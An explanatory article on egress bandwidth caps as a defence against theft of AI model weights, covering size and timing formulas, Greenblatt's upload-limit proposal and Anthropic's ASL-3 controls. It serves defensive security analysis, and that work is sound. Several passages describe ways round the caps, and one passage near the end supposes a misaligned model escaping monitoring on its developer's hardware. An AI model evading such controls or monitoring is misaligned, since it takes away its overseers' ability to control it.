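# Egress bandwidth caps and the amount of data needed to steal a model's weights

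## What an egress cap limits and how the size of a model is counted

An egress bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave a protected computer network in a given time. It does not restrict incoming data. AI developers have taken an interest in such caps as a defence against theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that define the model. Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a preliminary cap of its own in 2025.

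A large model's weight file is hundreds or thousands of gigabytes, while the answers the model sends its users are mostly short pieces of text. If outgoing bandwidth is capped at not much more than the answers need, copying the file out takes a long time. The defender hopes that someone notices the theft in the meantime, or that the model is out of date before the thief has all of it.

### What the thief wants and where it sits

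Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner, because the software that runs them is mostly generic and much of it is free. Running even a large model doesn't always take a data centre. For example, a compressed version of Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters whose weights the French company Mistral published in October 2026, runs on four Nvidia GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

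Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one) for the main training of its V4-Pro model. DeepSeek gives those weights away, but a company that keeps its weights private has paid for a comparable effort. The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards, and the owner cannot take the copied file back. The owner filters questions and answers and closes abusive accounts through its own servers, so these protections don't cover a copy running elsewhere. Anthropic names the use of a model without such protections as the danger of stolen weights.

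During inference, when a trained model is run to produce answers, its weights have to sit in the GPUs' fast memory. Akamai, a cloud company, explains that a GPU reads the entire model from memory for every token it writes. That is a slight simplification for many of the largest current models, which have a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network in these models consists of separate parts, called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. Mistral Large 4 activates 52 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so the server normally keeps all of them loaded. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a minimum of 646 GB of memory for A.X K2, a Korean model, at 8 bits per parameter.

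A complete copy of the weights therefore sits in the working memory of machines that spend all day exchanging messages with the public. A backup copy is easier to look after. The owner can put it behind an air gap, which means that no network connection links the machine to the outside. Inference servers with outside customers cannot work that way, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out. (How close a working service can come to an air gap matters for SL5, the strictest of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for model weights.)

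The text a model has to send out is small, though. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts one token of text at about 17 bits at most. A 1,000-token answer is then about 2 kilobytes, and a 2-terabyte weight file is as large as nearly a billion such answers.

### Caps, alarms and what they bound

An egress "limit" can mean either a hard cap or a detection threshold. Hardware enforces a hard cap, so data beyond it cannot leave, whether or not anyone is monitoring. A detection threshold is a level of traffic that raises an alarm or causes security systems to block a connection. The threshold is less disruptive, since legitimate traffic can occasionally exceed it and someone can investigate why. It also protects less, because it works only if monitoring detects the theft and the response comes in time.

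Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, show both kinds in one small experiment. They wanted to check that a company was using its chips to serve a model and not to train a new one, so they measured traffic between machines inside a cluster. Their basic design raises an alert when traffic crosses an agreed level. They also considered a hard limit of 1 MB per second, which would have kept their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Ordinary inference stayed below that limit except at the start, when the model was loaded onto the GPUs, because moving a whole model takes far more traffic than running it. An egress cap doesn't need an exception for loading, which brings weights in or moves them inside the protected network and so uses none of the outgoing allowance.

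A hard cap limits how much data can leave, however the attacker got in. Most security measures close off a particular route, such as a stolen password, a software flaw or a dishonest employee, so an attacker who finds a route nobody thought of gets past them. Redwood Research says that with a low enough cap, an attacker could have total control of the inference servers and still be unable to get the weights out, while the service went on answering customers. This holds only if whatever enforces the cap lies outside the part of the system the attacker controls. Such caps are also relatively simple to enforce, which leaves less to go wrong.

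The bound applies to the theft of any data, but the delay is significant only for very large files. A cap of 10 GB a day delays the theft of a 1 GB archive of source code by less than two and a half hours. Redwood Research draws the same contrast between weights and the usual targets of espionage, such as source code or the emails of dissidents. An egress cap is therefore suited to protecting weights, because they are large, but does almost nothing to protect a company's written secrets.

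An egress cap also limits only the data that passes through it. Someone can bypass it by carrying out a storage drive, so *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) assumes perfect physical security before discussing what upload limits can do. Data can also bypass the cap through a connection that the owner forgot to put behind it. If a company serves one model from several sites, each with its own copy and its own cap, an attacker who controls all the sites can upload up to the sum of the caps.

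### The two formulas

How long a theft takes depends on how much the thief has to move and how fast it can go. The size of a model's weights is

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Bits per parameter is the precision at which each weight is stored, usually 16 bits (two bytes) without compression. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

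The number of parameters in the formula is the total, including experts that are idle at any given moment. Model names can mislead because some give two counts. K2-Horizon 375B-A23B, for example, has a nominal total of 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active per token, and only the total matters for theft.

The bytes a thief must get out to end up with a useful model are the payload. In the simplest case the payload is the whole weight file, though an attacker may have ways to make it smaller. The time to steal it is then

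time = payload ÷ (cap × usable share)

The usable share is the fraction of permitted outgoing traffic that the attacker can use to carry stolen data. It equals 1 if the attacker has the entire channel, and less if the channel must also carry real answers to customers or if the defender checks what goes out. Redwood Research points out that even a cap too loose to rule out theft would force an attacker to control a substantial fraction of the outgoing bandwidth, which is itself an obstacle. Karvonen suggests lowering the share by filtering outgoing text with a small language model. He observes that the defender could then either raise the cap without losing protection or keep the same cap and lose fewer weights per hour. This works because the formula multiplies the cap by the usable share, so halving one has the same effect as halving the other.

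A hypothetical model of 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 2 TB. If egress is capped at 10 GB a day and the attacker can use the whole channel, stealing the model takes 2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day, or 200 days. If only a tenth of the channel is usable, it takes 2,000 days, about five and a half years.

Both starting figures are illustrative, not estimates of any company's model or limit. The parameter count is realistic, since Mistral Large 4 has the same one, but the cap is tight. At two bytes per token, 10 GB carries 5 billion tokens a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving a model of 671 billion parameters sends out about 1.4 MB per second at the upper end, or roughly 120 GB a day, which is twelve times the illustrative cap. If the cap were 120 GB a day and a thief could use all of it, they could take the same 2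 TB in about 17 days. The theft would therefore take 200 days only if the owner can run the service on 10 GB of outgoing traffic a day, and whether a large provider can do so is a practical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

If copying a model's weights takes 200 days, a security team has more than six months to notice the theft. That is also a fair part of a model's useful life. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026, with smaller updates in between. On that schedule, a thief who started copying a model on its release day would finish when it was more than halfway to being replaced. The copy might still be worth having, particularly to someone who wanted it for a purpose its owner forbids.

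### How large current models are

We can check the first formula against published figures for open-weight models, which anyone may download. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 379.167 billion parameters for its largest model. At 16 bits each, these take up 758 GB, which matches the size the paper gives for the final weights. The formula also fits the five smaller models in the family, the smallest of which has 1.078 billion parameters and a 2.2 GB file. The weights are much smaller than the training data released with the models, which takes up 21.6 TB.

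Kimi K3 is much larger by parameter count. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which comes to 1.4 TB by the formula. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported an actual download size of 1.56 TB, about 11% more. The download works out to roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because the format stores scaling factors along with the 4-bit numbers and some parts of the model keep a higher precision.

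DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its experts, which hold most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, use 4 bits per parameter. If every parameter used 4 bits, the file would be 800 GB, so the real file should be somewhat larger.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Time at 10 GB a day, whole channel usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 200 days |
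| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 16 | 758 GB | 76 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB | 156 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 for the experts | over 800 GB (calculated) | over 80 days |

Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the hypothetical model but a smaller file, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to how long a theft would take. Assuming 16 bits per parameter also favors the defender, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both store most of their largest models at about 4 bits.

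Units also cause small mismatches. The table in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 51.8 GiB with 16 bits per parameter. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, so the file is 55.6 GB. The formula gives 54 GB for a round 27 billion parameters.

This check is not possible for the leading closed models, because their developers do not disclose the sizes. Anthropic describes its weights only as "substantial in size". Sarbakysh and Moskvin write of hundreds of gigabytes or more for a frontier model, which is probably correct but not very informative. Kimi K3 offers an indirect hint. In Moonshot AI's own tests, it scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed Claude Fable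 5 by about ten points on a broader and harder exam taken without tools. A 1.56 TB file can evidently hold a model of roughly that ability, though the closed models could be several times larger, or smaller.

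## The 2024 proposal to limit uploads from inference servers

How tightly a provider can cap uploads without disrupting its service depends on how much text its model generates over its lifetime, compared with the size of the weights. *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024), posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 6 February 2024, estimated that an AI company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. If so, a tight cap could still leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. Greenblatt is not a security expert, spent about four hours on the write-up, and assumed that other people had already had the basic idea. The version on Redwood Research's blog contains the full argument.

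### Tokens and parameters

The argument starts from how companies choose the size of a model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training works best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained. At least one current model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, fits the rule closely, with about 21 training tokens per parameter.

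Greenblatt argues that if a model processes vastly more tokens for customers than it saw in training, its owner is spending far more on inference than on training and would do better to put some of that money into a more capable model. He therefore expects a top model's lifetime inference tokens to number at most 10 or 100 times its training tokens, and thinks they might be far fewer than its training tokens. From this he infers that inference tokens and parameters might be roughly similar in number.

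This step in the argument is weaker than it looks. Twenty training tokens per parameter, multiplied by 100, makes 2,000 tokens per parameter. An uncompressed token and a 16-bit parameter both take about two bytes, so if all those tokens were uploaded, the traffic would equal about 2,000 copies of the weights. The estimate leaves the defender a comfortable margin only at the low end of the proposal's range, or if most of the tokens never have to be uploaded.

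It also assumes that the company wants the most capable model rather than the one that is cheapest to run. Greenblatt accepted in later discussion that this assumption might put the result off by about a factor of ten. He had already made an exception for cheap models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which he thought OpenAI had trained on far more text than the rule recommends so that a small network would give good answers. An upload limit works worst for a small network that answers many questions.

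### Which tokens have to leave

Most of the tokens a model processes are inputs, such as questions, documents and code, which the servers have no reason to send back. Reasoning models also write long working notes before they answer, and these can stay on the servers unless a monitoring system flags them for review. Services that generate several answers and return only the best can likewise keep the rest on the servers. Agents are a little harder to handle, because a later request may refer to intermediate work, which the servers then have to store and label.

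A company's own researchers can be among the heaviest users. Greenblatt would put them in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit, since the results of much research can stay on a local network.

He proposes compressing the remaining data, the answers, by arithmetic coding with a second, weaker model. The sender and receiver run the same predictive model, and the sender transmits only the information the receiver needs to correct the predictions. A token to which the predictor assigned probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1 bit. Without prediction, a token takes about 17 bits.

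The strong model's weights are kept only in an inner data centre. An outer data centre deals with customers, and the upload limit applies to traffic from the inner data centre to the outer one. The outer data centre gives each question an ID number and passes it inward. If the answer involves random choices, the outer data centre also sends the seed, a number the inner servers use to generate those choices. The strong model writes its answer, and the inner servers use the weak model to compress it and send back only the compressed answer and the ID. The outer data centre decompresses the answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends the text to the customer.

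Since the outer data centre has no upload limit, a thief might well get the weak model, so it has to be one whose theft the company can accept, such as an open model or an old one. Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weak model for GPT-5. The company could train the weak model to imitate the strong one. It could also train the strong model to write shorter and more predictable answers, though this would make them somewhat worse.

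Customers like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the inner servers would have to send it in small pieces, and the extra data attached to each piece becomes significant. Greenblatt considers a message that carries 10 tokens for each of 128 customers, or about 128 bits of content at 0.1 bit per token. An ordinary internet packet uses at least 320 bits for addresses and control data, so he assumes a purpose-built protocol with an ID of only 8 or 16 bits for the whole batch.

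### The Pythia experiment

Greenblatt included as an appendix a small test by Fabien Roger of how well a weak model predicts a stronger one. Roger used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens. He first fine-tuned a big model on the answers in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. He then fine-tuned a small model on the big model's output and measured how many bits per token the small model needed to encode further answers from the big one. The three steps used separate parts of the collection, so the small model could not score well by memorising answers.

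Compression reduced the text to less than 1 bit per token, more than 17 times smaller than uncompressed tokens. Compression improved as the two models got larger, with the size gap between them held fixed. But Roger and Greenblatt thought scale alone was unlikely to bring the figure below 0.1 bits per token, and they suggested training the big model to be more predictable.

The test was also easy in that the big model always chose its most probable next token, whereas commercial services usually allow some randomness. Greenblatt expected the shared seed to handle this randomness, though he was not certain of the exact scheme. Rinberg and his co-authors have since written a paper on compressing answers, which they present as a follow-up to the post.

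### The estimate for GPT-6

Greenblatt worked through an example with GPT-6, which in early 2024 was a hypothetical model two generations ahead. He supposed that GPT-4 took up 1 TB when compressed and that each generation used 100 times as much computation as the one before. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 100 times the computation has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times as much text. GPT-5 would then take up 10 TB and GPT-6 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes.

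For the outgoing text he imagined that GPT-6 writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 100,000 tokens a book and 8 billion people, that makes 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If each token takes 0.1 bit, the books come to 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10¹³ bytes, which is a tenth of the weights. The result depends heavily on the compression:

| Bits per token | Size of 8 billion books | Compared with 100 TB of weights |
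|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 TB | one tenth |
| 1 | 100 TB | equal |
| 17 (uncompressed) | 1,700 TB | 17 times |

Suppose the company spreads this traffic evenly over a year and sets its cap to match. At 0.1 bit per token, a thief using the entire channel would have a tenth of the model after a year. At 1 bit per token, stealing the whole model would take the full year, and without compression it would take about three weeks. Roger's experiment supports the 1-bit figure, not the 0.1-bit one.

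Greenblatt chose the books only to give a sense of scale, but he later checked the figure against OpenAI's output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 accounted for a tenth of that, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and tenfold growth per generation would bring GPT-6 to 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens. That is a quarter of the book figure, which is close for estimates this rough.

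The size of the weights was the weaker assumption. Greenblatt noted that he had ignored efficiency improvements, which let smaller models match larger ones. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is about 1/64 the size of the GPT-6 he assumed. For a model that small, the 8 billion books at 0.1 bit per token would be more than six times the size of the weights.

### Enforcement and his odds

For physical security, Greenblatt describes a building with one entrance, thick concrete walls and a metal shield against radio signals, where guards search everyone who leaves. Splitters on the outgoing fibre cables feed several separate systems that count the uploaded data. Some of these systems use unusual hardware in case a manufacturer has planted a backdoor. The cables should be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, so that uploads remain limited even if all the counting fails. He would also check that nobody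 can smuggle out much information through side channels such as the timing of messages.

To fill even a loose cap with stolen data, a thief would have to spend a long time generating large amounts of fake customer traffic or hiding data in real answers. Researchers have since tested how well a defender can detect data hidden this way. The owner could also regularly rearrange the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together.

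Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force attackers to get past physical security. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that real effort on compressing answers and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said that the main unknown, the ratio of generated tokens to parameters, depends on figures that only the companies have.

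### Reported token volumes

Some of those figures are now public for Google. Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that Google's products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. At the May 2026 rate, Google takes about a week to process as many tokens as there are in Greenblatt's 8 billion books.

The comparison is unfair to him because the total covers every model Google runs and counts input tokens and hidden reasoning as well as visible output. When the total passed 980 trillion in June 2025, The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* attributed much of the rise to reasoning models and cited an estimate that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, from that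 autumn, treats the number as mainly a measure of computing effort, which an upload limit doesn't need to allow for.

The traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, is closer to what an upload limit has to handle. It was 7 billion tokens a minute according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it was nearly 32 billion a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). These figures still cover several models and include both input and output tokens.

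One figure covers a single model, Gemini 4 Neon. Google announced the model on 18 November 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and by 4 December it had processed 100 trillion API tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is about 6.25 trillion a day. Google has not published the model's size or said how many of the tokens were output, so any estimate of the ratio has to assume both. The table assumes that one token in ten leaves as visible text and that the weights take up 2 TB, like those of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

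| Bits per token | Answers per day | Time to copy 2 TB if the cap just fits the answers | Half a year of answers, compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (uncompressed) | 1.3 TB | 1.5 days | 120 times |
| 1 | 78 GB | 26 days | 7 times |
| 0.1 | 7.8 GB | 256 days | 0.7 times |

Only the last row fits under a cap of 10 GB a day, and it requires more compression than Roger achieved. If one token in a hundred leaves the servers, traffic is ten times smaller and every theft takes ten times as long, so the service would fit under the cap at 1 bit per token. Agents that read whole code repositories and write a few lines may well have such a ratio. The split between input and output therefore matters about as much as the compression, and Google could show what the split is by publishing one number.

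Spreading the service over several sites also slows the theft. If ten data centres share the traffic equally, each needs only a tenth of the cap, and a thief who controls one of them needs 15 days instead of a day and a half to copy the weights from an uncompressed service.

Neon is also the kind of model that Greenblatt expected to be difficult. Google sells it as a cheaper way to get close to the best performance, so it is meant for heavy use. Rijo reports that Google at first restricted access to its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A model with so few users sends out very little data, so a tight upload limit would inconvenience hardly anyone. Greenblatt's argument is much stronger for a restricted release like this than for a mass-market service.

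Use inside the company is growing too. Pichai said that Google's own developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. The May figure is about half of Neon's later API volume. If researchers and engineers work on ordinary office computers, the output they use has to pass through the capped connection along with the customers' output. This is a reason to consider the adjoining data centre seriously.

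The analysis above covers only text. Pichai also said that people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. At an assumed 100 KB each, those images come to 5,000 TB, so for an image model the ratio of output to weight size looks far too high for an upload limit to work.

### Smaller models and a reviewer's reply

Greenblatt became less confident in the proposal after OpenAI released o1-mini, an early reasoning model. It wrote 220 tokens per second, and from that speed he guessed, with very low confidence, that it had only about 100 billion parameters in total. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 200 GB, which a thief could upload in 20 days under a cap of 10 GB a day. He thought reasoning models gave companies a reason to keep networks small, because each answer required many more tokens. He did not abandon the idea, because users don't normally need to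 see the reasoning, so the extra tokens don't have to be uploaded.

A reviewer of the post replied that the move to reasoning had been a one-time gain and that models would almost certainly grow again from 2026. The reviewer thought that upload limits might take a company straight from the second of RAND's five security levels to the fourth. However, the reviewer was unsure whether very strong security is desirable, because it could make countries more willing to race.

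The reviewer was right about parameter counts but only partly right about file sizes. DeepSeek's largest model grew from 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024 to 1.6 trillion in 2026, but its file grew only from roughly 700 GB to somewhat over 800 GB because the newer model stores most of its weights in half as many bits. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in a year. If closed models have followed the same path, their weights have become smaller relative to traffic since 2024, which favors the attacker, although their owners may have kept the files larger.

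### Using the model in place

Greenblatt himself raised the objection that an attacker who controls the inference servers may not need to take the weights out. They could run the model on those servers, without the owner's monitoring, and send out only the answers.

An upload cap does almost nothing to stop text from leaking. One percent of a 10 GB daily allowance is 100 MB, which holds 50 million uncompressed tokens, or 500 short books of 100,000 tokens each. A cap low enough to make a difference would shut down the service.

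Greenblatt thought that unmonitored use of the model on the owner's GPUs would probably be much less bad than theft of the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. Once the owner finds the intrusion, the attacker loses access to the model and keeps only the saved answers. He guessed that an owner could make such use hard to hide for long, but described his own ideas for preventing it as not very compelling. How reassuring this is depends on the attacker's goal. A government that wants to run the model for thousands of its own staff, or fine-tune it for years, needs a copy of the weights, but someone who wants one working cyberattack may need only an afternoon of access.

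The attacker might also train a smaller imitation of the model on the owner's machines and steal that instead. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to hide, because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time. He also saw little advantage over training a model elsewhere, unless GPUs became extremely scarce.

He listed misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, among the reasons for securing weights. The objection is stronger for such a model than for a human thief, because the model already runs on the company's hardware and has no need to upload itself if it can escape monitoring there.

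## Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls under ASL-3

About fifteen months after Greenblatt's post, Anthropic applied limits of this general kind to a commercial model. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections it then had ready. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework under which more dangerous models get stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution because the model did clearly better than its predecessor in tests related to biological and other weapons.

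One half of ASL-3 deals with misuse by customers, mainly by filtering questions and answers. The other half, the security standard, protects the weights, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes four of them at some length: "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, a list of permitted software for company devices, and stricter review of code changes. Anthropic considered most of its controls normal practice at security-conscious organisations, but described the egress controls as more experimental.

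Anthropic seems to have added the egress bandwidth controls late. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the 17 security measures it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, and none of them is an egress limit.

### Limits and alarms

The controls limit the rate of traffic out of the secure computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic has not explained how the limit and the blocking work together, for instance whether traffic has a fixed ceiling or only a level at which blocking starts.

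Anthropic expected to eventually lower egress rates enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had already compromised a large part of Anthropic's systems. This forecast implies that the rates in May 2025 were not yet that low.

Even the forecast depends on detection. Greenblatt wanted a cap so tight that a theft would take too long whether or not anyone noticed it. Anthropic's aim is only that someone notices before the theft is complete, so the rate it needs depends on how quickly its security team works. Rearranging the formula for the time a theft takes gives

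highest safe rate = payload ÷ (detection time × usable share)

For the hypothetical 2 TB model, with the whole channel usable, this comes to:

| Time until someone notices | Highest safe outgoing rate |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 GB a day |
| 1 week | 286 GB a day |
| 30 days | 67 GB a day |
| 200 days | 10 GB a day |

A team that reliably notices a theft within a week can allow almost 30 times as much traffic as the illustrative cap of 10 GB a day, so Anthropic's version is much easier to combine with a busy service than Greenblatt's. However, nobody knows the detection time in advance. A company can measure it by having its own testers simulate thefts, but a real attacker may be more patient, and one who controls the servers may be able to tamper with the monitoring records.

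A volume-based alarm also becomes less effective as the service grows. Its threshold has to be above normal traffic peaks to avoid repeatedly interrupting customers. If traffic doubles, the threshold has to rise too, and the gap between ordinary traffic and the threshold probably widens, while the weights stay the same size unless the company moves to a larger model.

Anthropic also reported that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This benefit doesn't depend on the size of the weights, and it is plausible because recognising unusual traffic requires knowing what is usual. The company thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, and it saw the limits as a way to prepare by learning some of what that would involve.

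### Whom the standard covers

A model that needs the ASL-3 security standard must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, spells out which attackers count:

| Attackers | Covered by the standard? |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations | Yes |
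| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an employee | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build attacks on previously unknown software flaws | No |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
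| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No |

The word "sophisticated" in "sophisticated insider" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer who can request an hour on the right machine qualifies, regardless of how much they know about espionage.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision, but the people it newly excluded are those who could most easily copy the weights.

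Anthropic has given two reasons for leaving out the strongest attackers. In the 2025 policy, it argued that they would not gain much. The weapons threshold behind ASL-3 concerns people with about an undergraduate science degree, and a state with its own weapons programme would learn little from a model at that level. This reason weakens as models improve, and it doesn't apply to a state that wants the weights for another purpose, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the second reason, which is that defending against the strongest attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

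The exclusions cover roughly the attackers against whom a tight egress limit is most valuable. A criminal group is likely to fail earlier, when it tries to steal a password or get a second person's approval, while a capable state or a well-placed insider could get past those measures. Egress limits may still slow such attackers, since a limit on bytes applies to whoever sends them, as long as the sender cannot switch it off. But Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 as a whole would stop these attackers.

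### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not published the rate, so outsiders cannot use the formula above to work out whether a theft would take days or years. There is good reason to keep an alarm's threshold secret, because a thief who knew it could try to stay below it. The case for secrecy is weaker for a hard cap, which limits a thief equally whether or not they know the number.

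The coverage of the egress limits is also unknown. In February 2026 Anthropic sold its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 2025 report lists controls that outside partners must match, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs and penetration testing. Egress limits are not on the list, though it only gives examples. It is equally unclear whether the limits protect models that Anthropic keeps at the lower ASL-2 level, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

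Anthropic has released no test results for the egress controls. It said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its initial ASL-3 design and that its own testers had simulated attacks, but it did not link any of their findings to the egress limits. Its plans for the security programme included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had exceptions when ASL-3 began, and even one exception can be enough to defeat an egress limit.

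### The dispute over cloud partners

Much of the outside criticism has concerned companies that host the model. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post by Oliver Habryka, argues that a model's weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large companies with an interest in AI, and if one of their executives approved a theft, their staff could physically access the machines, where the weights have to be decrypted, at least briefly, for the model to run. Habryka concludes that Anthropic was probably breaching its own policy.

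He did not think a theft was likely. In the discussion he estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He complained that the policy made a specific promise about a class of attackers that did not depend on how motivated they were.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this meant that even a partner with an executive's backing could not extract the weights, Clinton pointed to the 14 May change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders.

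A second Anthropic employee also thought the scenario was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer. He found some support for this on a US government cybersecurity page, but said his reading might be unusual. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their own customers. He later narrowed his position. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to the systems that process the weights. His impression was that a partner's staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights were in scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. He did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

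The policy's wording favours Habryka. The policy defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's own staff. If a cloud company's workers are not insiders, they belong with the corporate espionage teams that Anthropic says it can withstand, though it has published little evidence of this. If they are insiders, the footnote excludes everyone with access to a machine that runs the model. Habryka thought this could mean 2,000 to 3,000 people, and he had expected 50 to 100. The second employee disputed this and thought that most of those excluded worked at Anthropic.

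The argument was about security in general, but egress limits are especially weak against a host, whose staff are already in the building and could try to read the memory of a running server. The host may also own the equipment that enforces the limit. Another participant believed that the weights ran inside locked-down hardware that released the decryption keys only when needed. If so, that hardware would do far more than a bandwidth limit to stop a cloud company's staff.

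Anthropic could have settled the question when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. That month's Risk Report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, and still covers the threat of corporate espionage.

### The controls in 2026

The February report lists egress controls first among ten notable security measures, but its description of them is more modest than the one from 2025. According to the report, the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", which is true of almost any limit. The report omits the words "preliminary" and "experimental", as well as the forecast of rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, and it does not say that Anthropic had reached that goal. The omissions may mean only that Anthropic was describing existing controls rather than planned ones.

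"Multi-terabyte" is more informative than the 2025 phrase, "substantial in size". If it means 2 TB or more per model, the hypothetical model is at the small end of what Anthropic has to protect, and stealing one of its models at any given rate would take at least as long as in the table above.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included lists of required security measures, an approach Anthropic came to regard as too rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections but lets it change the specifics. The policy's summary of Anthropic's plans lists the filters and the checks on trusted customers, but describes the security measures only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic could therefore replace the egress limits with something it considered equally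 strong. The new policy changes little in practice, because the old requirements did not mention egress limits either.

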